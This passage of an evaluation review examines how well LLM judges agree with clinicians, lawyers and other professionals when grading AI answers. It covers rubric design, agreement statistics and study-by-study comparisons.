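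On the five-point scale, weighted kappa between the judge and the experts was 0.69, within the range of 0.53 to 0.82 between experts. On the two-way verdict, kappa was only 0.29 and varied far more, with a standard deviation of 0.29 compared with 0.10 on the five-point scale.

The instructions probably explain much of the difference. They defined every point on the scale, with 3 meaning good correspondence with minor differences and 4 meaning essentially identical. For the two-way verdict, they gave only the labels "incorrect" and "correct", without specifying whether a revision with minor differences should pass. GPT-4o apparently applied a very strict standard. When it graded its own revisions, it gave 75% of them a score of 3 or 4 but accepted only 20% as correct, close to the 25% that it scored 4.

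The difference is partly due to how the two kappas are calculated. This weighted kappa penalises disagreements by the square of their distance, so a one-point gap counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point gap. The ordinary kappa for the two-way verdict counts every disagreement in full. For a fairer comparison, an evaluator could convert the judge's and the experts' five-point scores to "3 or above" and "below 3", then calculate kappa on those verdicts.

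*RubricsTree* shows that yes-or-no criteria can work well when each one covers a single feature. For example, an answer either names a particular drug or it doesn't. A long document can be partly right, so a graded scale suits it if experts describe each level. When a decision requires a cut-off, such as whether to release an answer to a patient, experts should say which level is good enough.

Written levels can also make judgments of severity more consistent. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, leading models disagreed about how serious the errors in clinical notes were until the researchers gave them a written severity scale. Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked 32 grades based on the scale. They agreed exactly with 25 and differed by one level on the other seven. The models also rated more errors "critical" when they used the scale, so the wording of a scale can change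 how severe the results look.

### Reference answers and outside evidence

A reference answer gives the judge specialist knowledge about one question. Genovese and colleagues cite evidence that human-written references help judges even on objective criteria.

A reference answer is not enough by itself. The first prompt that Krolik and colleagues tested included reference answers, yet its average error was 1.20 points, and LLM judges still did poorly on a Polish legal exam when given a reference analysis. A single reference answer does not show which of its points are essential or what else would be acceptable. Experts can mark the essential points, list acceptable alternatives and name the errors that should fail an answer. They should also date the reference, because guidelines change.

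When the evaluator knows the questions in advance, the simplest way to give the judge further evidence is to put the relevant guideline or dosing table in the prompt. If questions arrive unpredictably or depend on long records, the judge may need to look up evidence itself. VeriFact, a system described by Genovese and colleagues, splits a hospital summary into separate statements, retrieves related passages from the patient's record, and has an LLM decide whether those passages support each statement. It agreed with clinicians on up to 93% of statements, and agreement improved as it retrieved more facts.

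VeriFact often labelled clinicians' own statements "not supported" because the clinicians had used information missing from the record. A judge that looks things up needs a separate verdict for "no evidence found", so that missing evidence does not count as an error.

Looking things up also adds cost and does not always improve the result. On three benchmarks, You et al. compared five judges that carry out their own checks and found uneven gains over ordinary judges. Those benchmarks mostly tested preferences between answers, so they provide little evidence on whether a search would help a judge check a drug dose. An evaluator can find out by running the same judge on the same answers with and without the search.

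### A worked example: "Is this advice safe?"

Suppose a 58-year-old has colorectal cancer that has spread to the liver. The patient's record includes a severe allergic reaction to oxaliplatin, a chemotherapy drug, but no RAS or BRAF test results. The doctor asks an AI system whether to start chemotherapy with cetuximab. Cetuximab does not help patients whose tumours have a RAS mutation, and a BRAF mutation can also change the choice of treatment.

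"Is this advice safe?" leaves the judge to work out all of this. An evaluator and an oncologist could replace it with five criteria:

| Criterion | How to decide doubtful answers |
|---|---|
| Says that the RAS and BRAF results are missing | A general remark that "more tests may help" fails |
| Advises getting the results before giving cetuximab | "Start now and stop if a mutation is found" fails |
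| Says that a RAS mutation would rule out cetuximab | Any wording with the same meaning passes |
| Recommends no treatment that contains oxaliplatin | Naming such a treatment only to warn against it passes |
| Invents no details about the patient | Any test result or past treatment absent from the record fails |

If the AI system lists its recommended drugs in a separate field, a program can check that field for oxaliplatin and for combinations that contain it, such as FOLFOX. If the answer is in ordinary prose, an LLM judge should check this criterion, because a program that searched for "FOLFOX" would also reject an answer that warned against it. The evaluator could fail any answer that recommends oxaliplatin, or that recommends giving cetuximab before the test results arrive, however well it meets the other criteria.

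The five criteria leave out doses, kidney and liver function, other medicines, the patient's wishes, and how long treatment can safely wait. An answer could meet all of them and still recommend a dangerous dose, so the evaluator should report that an answer met these criteria, not that it is safe. The evaluator can also ask the judge, "Does the answer contain any other advice that could cause serious harm?", and send doubtful answers to an expert without changing the score. If the same problem keeps appearing, the expert can add a criterion for it.

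### Coverage and judgement

One objection to checklists is that they reward completeness, whereas experts often show judgement by leaving things out or putting the urgent step first. A reply that lists ten possible diagnoses may meet every criterion but help a doctor less than one that names the two most likely. Genovese and colleagues consider it unresolved how to assess harm, empathy or clinical adequacy without reducing them to checklists that fail to reflect real clinical decisions.

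Experts can write much of their judgement into the criteria. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, weights each criterion from 1 for "additional" to 4 for "critical", so several minor points cannot easily make up for a serious failure. The cancer-care rubrics allow scores below zero, so an answer can lose points as well as fail to gain them. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* scores relevance separately from coverage, which also exposes padding.

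Criteria can also test whether a system refrains from acting when it should. In 348 of the questions that Zhang and colleagues used, the right response was to ask for missing information. Because they had defined the errors in advance, their program could record when a model recommended action although the guideline called for stopping, or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made these errors on about 21% of the guideline questions, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models.

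Criteria written in advance do not cover considerations that nobody foresaw. An unusual but sound plan may fail them, and two answers with the same total score may differ in ways that experts recognise but have not put into words. To see how much this matters, an evaluator can ask experts for an overall verdict on a sample of answers before they see the checklist scores. If the experts reject answers with high scores, their reasons may suggest new criteria. Human reviewers should assess any qualities that the experts cannot turn into criteria.

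### Revising the rubric

A rubric usually needs testing before a judge uses it. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends that experts write the criteria, label 30 to 50 samples with reasons, and revise the rubric wherever they disagree until kappa reaches at least 0.61. It treats a lower kappa as a sign that the rubric is too vague, but experts can also disagree for other reasons, so a clearer rubric will not always raise kappa.

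Agreement between LLM judges can't replace a check against expert grades. *Agreement Without Alignment* describes a way to clarify rubrics without any expert labels. The revised rubrics made the judges agree more with one another, but not with humans. Experts should therefore grade some new answers after each revision, so that the evaluator can see whether the judge's grades have moved closer to theirs.

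## How judges compare with clinicians

Researchers have compared LLM judges with qualified experts more often in medicine than in any other specialised field. Some judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another, while others give scores that barely correlate with physicians' scores.

### Judges that come close to physicians

OpenAI checked HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians' verdicts on 34 yes-or-no criteria and reported a macro F1 of 0.709. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, give ranges for parts of the benchmark: 0.572 to 0.706 between the grader and physicians, and 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians. (The overall figure can lie outside the first range because the mix of verdicts changes when the parts are combined.)

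In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) ran HealthBench with a different grader, Gemma-4-31B, and compared the scores it gave one model with those OpenAI had published. That comparison can show whether the two graders produce similar totals, but not whether Gemma agrees with physicians. The totals also depend on length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. One medically trained model scored 9.9 percentage points higher than its original version, but only 4.6 points higher after the researchers adjusted for length.

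MedHELM, a collection of medical benchmarks, uses a jury of LLM judges to score accuracy, completeness and clarity from 1 to 5. According to Li, Akhtar and colleagues, the jury's intraclass correlation with clinicians was 0.47, against 0.43 between clinicians. The jury therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but on these criteria one clinician's score was a poor guide to another's.

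Agreement was much higher at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgical patients and an AI assistant. Two physicians independently sorted each exchange into one of four predefined categories and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician's help when necessary.

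| Physicians' verdict | Exchanges | Judge gave the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Question within the assistant's remit, good response | 884 | 94% |
| Question within its remit, faulty or missing response | 324 | 91% |
| Question outside its remit, properly declined or redirected | 44 | 95% |
| Question outside its remit, wrongly answered | 33 | 85% |

Overall agreement was 93.1%, with a kappa of 0.85. When the researchers merged the categories into "correct" and "incorrect", the judge's sensitivity was 94.6% and its specificity 90.2%. It passed 35 of the 357 responses that physicians had rejected, and rejected 50 that they had accepted. Half of those 50 were relevant responses that it rejected as incomplete or too vague. Because the two kinds of error largely cancelled out, the judge's verdicts gave the assistant an accuracy of 71.1%, close to the physicians' 72.2%.

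The judge followed the same sequence of decisions as the physicians, and its prompt included worked examples and approved clinical guidance. Before the test, the team revised the prompt using 132 questions that physicians had invented, then left it unchanged.

Both the judge and the assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. If both had the same gaps in knowledge, the judge would tend to pass errors that the physicians caught, so using a different model for the judge might have raised its agreement with the physicians. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treated exchanges as independent even though each patient contributed an average of about 11.

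### Case-specific criteria in China and Japan

HealthBench checked its grader only on criteria that recur across thousands of conversations, not on those written for individual conversations. Three Asian benchmarks provide better evidence on case-specific criteria.

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), physicians wrote yes-or-no criteria for Chinese laboratory cases. Three other physicians then gave verdicts on 1,296 items, each pairing one criterion with an answer from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The automated grader, CEC Agent, reached a macro F1 of 0.930 against the physicians' majority verdict. The physicians averaged 0.904 when each was compared with a reference based on the other two.

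Both the grader and the physicians did worst at judging whether an answer had applied medical evidence correctly to the patient (0.848 and 0.801). The grader scored below the physicians only on detecting critical errors (0.906 against 0.930), and that gap was well within the margin of error. All the answers came from one model, so the result may not hold for answers written in another style.

For *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians per case graded an AI system's answers, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements. Nine judge configurations then graded the same answers, 997 items in all. Their F1 scores against the settled verdicts, balanced across the two possible verdicts, ranged from 0.795 for GPT-6.1-Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B without extended reasoning. The physicians scored only 0.756 against each other.

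The best judge was probably about as accurate as one physician. Its kappa of 0.70 corresponds to roughly 85% agreement with the final verdicts. The two physicians agreed with each other on only 75.6% of items, but this does not show that the judges outperformed them, because the final verdicts were a more reliable standard to match than one physician's verdicts. Each disagreement was settled in favour of one physician, so on average a physician matched the final verdict on 75.6% of items plus half of the other 24.4%, or about 88%. That figure favours the physicians, since their own verdicts helped to form the standard.

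*ClinConsensus* makes a fairer comparison because it tested judges against two separate groups of physicians, using 82,500 verdicts. GPT-5.1's macro F1 averaged 0.759 against the two groups, close to the 0.772 between the groups. But GPT-5.1 was much stricter, marking 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. An evaluator who used it to estimate the share of criteria a system meets would get a result 14 to 17 percentage points below the physicians' figures.

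The developers also tested Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Its macro F1 rose from 0.777 to 0.826 after training on physicians' verdicts. The training and test answers came from different AI systems but may have concerned the same cases, so the trained judge could do worse on new cases. On the full benchmark, the trained judge and GPT-5.1 placed four of the same systems in their top five, though they differed in strictness.

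### The Rwandan study

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) got much less favourable results in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used questions that Rwandan community health workers had written about typical patients, with answers from five AI systems and local clinicians. This material came from an earlier study comparing the answers, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

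Six Rwandan general practitioners graded the answers to about 500 questions from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omissions, likelihood of harm and understanding of local context. Two clinicians scored each answer independently, then discussed any scores more than one point apart, guided by a third clinician. The researchers excluded the few questions on which the clinicians still disagreed. Five LLM judges received the full rubric, four examples of human scores and an instruction to ignore the length of the answers.

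The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the average score that clinicians and each judge would give on each criterion. A judge counted as equivalent if there was at least a 95% probability that its average lay within 0.2 points of the clinicians'. It counted as lenient if there was at least a 95% probability that its average lay above that range, and as harsh if the same was true below it. Any other result was inconclusive.

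| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Scores compared with clinicians' | Effect of length on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 | Close overall | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | More lenient | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Much harsher | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Much more lenient | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | More lenient | 1.98 |

The paper's discussion reports one match between GPT-5 and clinicians, but its detailed results show two. GPT-5 was harsh on eight criteria, and Gemini was lenient on eight. No judge passed the researchers' separate test of equivalence across all criteria together.

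The last column shows how much the odds of a higher score rose with each standard deviation of extra length. The clinicians' figure was 1.20, the same as GPT-5's. Claude matched the clinicians' average scores on the most criteria, but length affected its scores far more than theirs. On the criterion for irrelevant content, which should penalise padding, every judge except GPT-5 was too lenient.

The equivalence rule compares averages, so a judge could pass it while giving high scores to the wrong answers. Agreement on individual answers was low. Weighted kappa averaged 0.22 between judges and clinicians, 0.32 between clinicians and 0.53 between judges. The clinicians' discussions probably raised the 0.32 figure.

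The researchers also combined the judges into juries. The best jury matched clinicians on five criteria, one more than Claude alone, while a jury that gave all five judges equal weight matched clinicians on only one. The researchers had chosen the best jury's weights to fit the same clinicians' scores, so that jury might do worse on new answers.

No judge or jury matched the clinicians on demographic bias. Nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians thought some answers were biased. The criterion's wording may have contributed to the disagreement, although nobody tested this. The criterion is called "Potential for Demographic Bias", but its question asks how far the response avoids bias.

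The clinicians were also biased, favouring answers written by clinicians more strongly than any judge with a reported figure favoured answers from its own model family. Yet Rutunda and colleagues found that the clinicians scored the AI systems higher on average than they scored the human authors, so the preference presumably appears only after adjusting for other differences between answers and raters.

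The clinicians graded 108 of the questions in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, and the rest in English. For four of the five judges, the average gap from the clinicians' scores was larger in Kinyarwanda than in English, by 0.05 points for Claude and up to 0.24 for MedGemma, though the increase for Gemini was uncertain. The gap for the fifth judge, GPT-OSS, was 0.13 points smaller, and the gap for the equally weighted jury was nearly the same in both languages. The questions differed between the two languages, which may explain some of these results.

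Clinicians received $9.17 for each response they graded. Claude, the most expensive judge, cost about $0.12 per response in either language. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, having clinicians check the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the clinicians' fee. Having Claude grade them all would cost somewhat under $2 million.

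### Triage advice and safety comparisons

The lowest agreement comes from a study of two AI systems that tell patients how urgently they need care. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, had two critical care clinicians and GPT-5.2 score both systems on 40 cases, using 13 criteria and a scale from 1 to 6. The correlation between GPT-5.2 and the clinicians averaged 0.19 for each system. This average overstates their agreement, because the researchers counted negative correlations as positive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the clinicians about as closely as GPT-5.2 did.

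The correlation is low partly because clinicians gave one system an average of 5.98 out of 6 for clarity, which left almost no variation for a judge to reproduce. Overall, both judges preferred the same system as the clinicians. However, the clinicians knew which system had produced each response, which may have influenced their scores.

For one of the systems, the researchers also gave GPT-5.2 reference responses prepared by clinicians. The correlation between its ratings and the clinicians' rose from 0.31 to 0.73 on whether the recommended care was appropriate, and from 0.44 to 0.63 on whether the system had asked enough questions. It fell from 0.48 to 0.39 on diagnosis and stayed near zero on fluency and brevity. With only 40 cases, the smaller changes may be due to chance.

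Safety was also difficult when judges compared two answers. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested Gemma-4-31B on 576 pairs where every clinician who reviewed the pair had preferred the same answer or called it a tie. The judge's kappa was 0.58 for overall preference but 0.31 for safety, which was almost the same as between clinicians. Using only these pairs removed the hardest cases, so the kappa for overall preference is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use.

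The team also used Gemma-4-31B and Gemini 3.6 Flash to check medical training data. The judges found only three of six factual errors and one of four invented claims. These samples are very small, but the results suggest that a judge may choose the better of two answers and still miss errors in both.

### How often researchers validate medical judges

Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 49 medical studies that used LLM judges, published up to January 2026, and found that 13 involved no human experts in validation. The other 36 had a median of three experts. Of all 49 studies, 36 reported no tests for bias, only one tested for demographic bias, and none checked whether the judge's verdicts stayed stable over time.

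*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies, 46 of them published in the first two months of 2026. Where researchers compared judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied considerably between tasks. The most common judge was GPT-4o, which 34 studies used and which several generations of newer models have since replaced.

In the review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, reported agreement was highest for structured clinical documents, at 0.82 to 0.93, and lowest for complex reasoning, at 0.47 to 0.71. These ranges combine different statistics, so they show only a rough pattern. Collaco and colleagues cite two studies of clinical summaries that fit this pattern. In one, a judge reached an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with human evaluators, and in the other, a jury reached a kappa of about 0.81 with a panel of physicians.

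### Why the results differ

The table shows judges' agreement with clinicians alongside clinicians' agreement with one another. The figures are comparable within a row but not between rows that use different measures. In the *JHealthBench-L* row, the judge also had a more reliable standard to match.

| Study | Judge | Grading format | Judge and clinicians | Between clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
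| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | Yes or no, shared criteria | Macro F1 0.57–0.71 | 0.57–0.73 |
| MedHELM | Jury | Three scales, 1–5 | Intraclass correlation 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Zhao and colleagues | CEC Agent | Yes or no, case-specific | Macro F1 0.93 | 0.90 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Qwen3.8-27B | Yes or no, case-specific | Balanced F1 0.85 | 0.76 |
| *ClinConsensus* | GPT-5.1 | Yes or no, case-specific | Macro F1 0.76 | 0.77 |
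| Williams and colleagues | Five judges, averaged | Eleven scales, 1–5 | Weighted kappa 0.22 | 0.32 |

Some of the difference comes from how researchers define success. In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 came close to physicians on macro F1 but graded so strictly that it would probably have failed an equivalence test on average scores like the Rwandan one. However, the Rwandan judges also fell short of clinicians on individual answers, so the choice of test does not explain the whole difference.

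Williams and colleagues suggest that HealthBench was easier to grade than their own study because it used case-specific yes-or-no criteria instead of general scales. This is plausible, but none of the studies in the table graded the same answers both ways. HealthBench's grader did well on shared criteria, so criteria need not be case-specific for a judge to match physicians. MedHELM's jury matched clinicians on 1–5 scales, although the clinicians agreed poorly with each other. The best support is the gain from yes-or-no criteria in *RubricsTree*, though the content of the criteria may explain part of that gain.

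*JHealthBench-L* tested whether criteria need to suit the country by grading identical answers with translated HealthBench criteria and with versions that physicians had adapted for Japan. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose text differed, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded unchanged criteria again. In a chest-pain case translated from Brazilian Portuguese, the original criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 answers met it, but 48 met the Japanese version, which required Japan's emergency number, 119.

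Those errors came from the criteria, not the judge. Over a third of the problems the Japanese team corrected were already in HealthBench's original rubrics. One rubric deducted eight points for correct first-aid advice, and another both rewarded and penalised stopping the same medicine. A judge can agree closely with physicians on whether an answer meets such a criterion and still produce an invalid score.

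It is unclear whether the Rwandan judges failed because they lacked local knowledge. Williams and colleagues did not try adding Rwandan guidelines to the prompt, and the judges failed completely on demographic bias, but not on the criterion on local context.

Better prompts probably explain part of the Mayo Clinic's result, but its team did not test the judge without the guidance, the examples or the revisions. The triage study tested the effect of reference answers separately and found that they helped on some clinical criteria but not on others. In *ClinConsensus*, training on physicians' verdicts improved agreement.

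The choice of judge matters, since judges given the same answers in Rwanda matched clinicians on between none and four of the criteria. A newer or larger model is not necessarily better. GPT-6.1-Sol came last of nine on the Japanese criteria, and the untrained Qwen3-8B slightly outperformed GPT-5.1 on the Chinese ones. Developers have since replaced the main commercial judges in the Rwandan study, but its questions, answers and clinicians' scores are public, so an evaluator can test a current model without hiring anyone to grade the answers again.

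## How judges compare with lawyers, financial experts and other professionals

LLM judges have matched lawyers and financial experts at checking answers against detailed criteria that experts wrote in advance. They have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves whether a legal argument was sound. Long files and spreadsheets are also harder to grade, because the LLM has to open and inspect them first.

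### Checklists in law and finance

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 realistic questions about law and finance, collected from 182 professionals. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional charter or at least six years' experience. For each question, an expert wrote 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria with weights from −10 to 10, and a second expert reviewed them. One criterion, for example, deducts points if the answer discusses a section of US tax law that is irrelevant to the question. The expert has already decided that the section is irrelevant, so the LLM judge only has to check whether the answer discusses it.

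To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts and three LLMs grade answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the questions. The table gives each LLM's average agreement with the two experts and the experts' agreement with each other.

| Grader | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| Second expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

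GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. Neither was clearly better than the experts, because both scored higher on kappa but lower on macro F1. The researchers chose o4-mini because it cost less.

A kappa of 0.59 is modest for criteria that the experts had tried to make objective. In a separate check, independent experts agreed on the validity of 93.9% of the criteria, so the disagreement was probably more about whether a particular answer met the criteria than about what a good answer should contain. The published figures also combine law with finance. They combine GPT-5's answers with Claude's too, so they cannot be used to check whether o4-mini, an OpenAI model, graded GPT-5 more leniently.

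### The Polish procurement exam

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three AI systems for the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates have two hours to draft a judgment from the facts of a case. The official examining committee marked the three drafts. GPT-4o then marked them using criteria from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis.

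Each cell gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second. The marks for legal provisions are part of those for substance.

| Draft by | Legal provisions (of 30) | Substance (of 90) | Language (of 10) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 30 / 80 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 23 / 82 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 / 28 | 5 / 77 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

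The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three drafts and GPT-4o would have passed them all. The drafts cited articles that did not exist or did not apply, or repeated provisions from the case description without analysing them. GPT-4o still gave each draft 28 out of 30 for its use of the law. Its overall marks had a spread of only 5, compared with 29 for the committee's. The drafts were written so persuasively that even the committee first took them for sound legal work and found the errors only on closer reading.

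The study tested one judge on three drafts about a single case, so it cannot show how LLM judges perform in law generally. GPT-4o is also several generations old. The criteria were broad. For example, the 30-mark criterion for legal provisions covered whether the draft used existing, necessary and applicable laws.

### German legal cases

*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of exam marking, varied both the judge and the guidance. It had 27 models grade German law students' solutions to two cases on the national scale of 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. The public-law case came from a five-hour mock exam, and the instructor who set it had marked the 16 scripts. The criminal-law case was a take-home assignment with 71 scripts, which research assistants had marked. Those scripts averaged about 6,600 words, compared with 1,500 in public law.

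The researchers tried four prompts: a bare instruction to grade, and detailed instructions with a rubric that allotted points, a sample solution, or both. They measured agreement with the human grades using weighted kappa.

| Judge | Public law, bare prompt | Public law, rubric and solution | Criminal law, bare prompt | Criminal law, rubric and solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
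| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

With full guidance, GPT-5 agreed with the public-law instructor as closely as human assistants who had the rubric did, at 0.91 in both cases. The researchers call this result preliminary because it covers only 16 scripts. Criminal law had no human comparison, so it is unclear whether a second examiner would have done much better than GPT-5's 0.60. The criminal-law scripts were longer and more open-ended. A legal expert also had to reconstruct the rubric from the instructor's guidance, and may not have weighted the points as the instructor intended.

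The rubric generally helped more than the sample solution. In criminal law, GPT-5 reached 0.56 with the rubric alone and 0.39 with the solution alone. A sample solution shows what earns full marks, but the judge still has to work out what a partly correct answer is worth. Al Zubaer and colleagues also cite a study of 205 American law exam scripts, in which GPT-5's correlation with professors' grades reached 0.93 with a detailed rubric and 0.80 without one.

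GPT-4o did poorly on both German cases even with full guidance, which suggests the choice of judge explains much of the Polish result. But a newer model is not always a safer choice. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released after GPT-5, agreed less with the human graders when it had the rubric and solution than when it had neither.

Combining weaker judges usually helped when they had full guidance. In public law, the median grade from Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B reached 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the best of the three. The largest gain was 0.15, in criminal law, from taking the lowest grade given by three smaller models. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark for German public law, cites the 0.15 gain in support of its own jury, although the largest gain in public law with full guidance was 0.09. The researchers compared the median and the lowest grade on the same scripts, so the better method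 may do less well on new scripts.

### Finding a point and weighing an argument

These results differ partly because some tasks required more legal judgment from the LLM judge than others. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) required little, because each question about a statute came with an official answer. Its LLM judge gave the same verdict as human raters on 88.3% of responses. The raters were two of the paper's authors, not legal experts, but they agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88) because they could compare each response with the official answer. The judge was stricter than the raters. It rejected 15% of the responses they accepted, often for lacking detail, and accepted only 3% of those they rejected.

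LLM judges face a harder problem when the rubric doesn't specify how much a flaw matters. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 essay answers out of 10. Everyone had the official grading rules and a model answer. In three essays, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the rules didn't specify how heavily to penalise this. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

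Of the 26 judges, 22 gave these essays scores at or near those of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. Across all 15 answers, three leading judges (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) agreed with one another far more than the examiners did, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure like kappa that allows more than two raters) of 0.77, compared with 0.36. On the two questions where the rules were clear, alpha was 0.75 for both groups, so the judges' extra consistency came from sharing one reading of an unclear rule. Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that an evaluator who picks the judge closest to the panel's average will tend to adopt the majority reading without noticing that there was another.

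*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human-rights cases, provides limited evidence of the same divide between finding a point and weighing it. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with human annotators 96% to 98% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, but their correlations with the annotators on how thoroughly the step was carried out were only 0.16 to 0.33. Nearly every step was present, so a judge that always answered "present" would also have scored very well. The annotators' own thoroughness scores varied so little that their alpha was 0.09, which left almost no differences for the judges to reproduce.

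### Reports, spreadsheets and other finished work

Professionals often produce files rather than short answers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gathered tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants, nurses and engineers. For each of 220 public tasks, experts in the occupation compared an AI system's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Comparisons took over an hour on average, and an expert's first comparison on a task averaged 109 minutes, or about $86 of their time at median wages.

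OpenAI also trained a grader, based on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, to make the same comparisons. The researchers gave two verdicts full credit if they matched, half if only one was a tie, and none if they favoured opposite sides. The grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, which makes both figures less impressive.

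The grader and experts agreed more often on weaker AI systems, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. The grader did worst relative to experts on OpenAI's stronger models, and the researchers link this to evidence of self-preference. OpenAI recommends expert comparison as the main method and does not regard the grader as a full substitute.

The researchers marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable and left them out of the agreement figures. The grader had no internet access, so it could not assess tasks such as finding music online. It could run only Python, which ruled out three software tasks in other languages. It also had trouble with sounds other than speech, and missing fonts made some documents look different to the grader than they would to a client.

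Two 2026 papers reused GDPval but changed the grading. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) still compared the AI system's work with a human professional's, but used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge and gave it the task's rubric. The judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. The 72% is also not comparable with OpenAI's figure, because *Joules-to-GDP* counted a tie as a win for the AI system. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports rubric scores instead of comparisons and leaves out 19 multimodal tasks, including some from film editors and audio technicians.

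*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, extends the rubric approach to 200 professional tasks involving material such as blueprints, medical scans and maps, with an average of 71 yes-or-no criteria each. The grader, GPT-6 Luna, views the finished pages as images and runs code to inspect the files. It needs both methods because extracting the text loses charts and layout, while an image of a spreadsheet doesn't show its formulas.

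For 50 of the tasks, three experts independently graded one AI system's work. The LLM grader, GPT-6 Luna, agreed with the experts on 96.2% of verdicts, while the experts agreed with one another on 99.8%. The grader passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts failed, for example when the correct figure appeared in a file but was not the system's final answer. It failed 2.1% of the criteria that most experts passed, sometimes because it read the code of an interactive file without running it. The test covered only the more heavily weighted criteria, so the results may differ for minor formatting checks.

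Each MKA criterion states the expected value or feature, so neither GPT-6 Luna nor the experts had to decide which of two reports a client would prefer. The higher agreement therefore does not mean that GPT-6 Luna would beat OpenAI's grader at OpenAI's task.

### "As good as a second expert"

On GDPval, the grader agreed with experts only five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Whether that makes it nearly as good as a second expert depends on how an evaluator uses its verdicts.

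A simplified calculation shows what the gap means for a single decision. Suppose that every comparison has one right verdict, that there are no ties, and that experts and the grader make mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong. To agree 70.8% of the time, each must be right about 82% of the time:

0.822² + 0.178² ≈ 0.71

To agree with such an expert 65.7% of the time, the grader must be right about 74% of the time:

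(0.743 × 0.822) + (0.257 × 0.178) ≈ 0.66

The grader would therefore be wrong in about 26 of 100 comparisons and an expert in about 18. The five-point gap in agreement means the grader makes over 40% more errors than the expert, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to send a particular report to a client.

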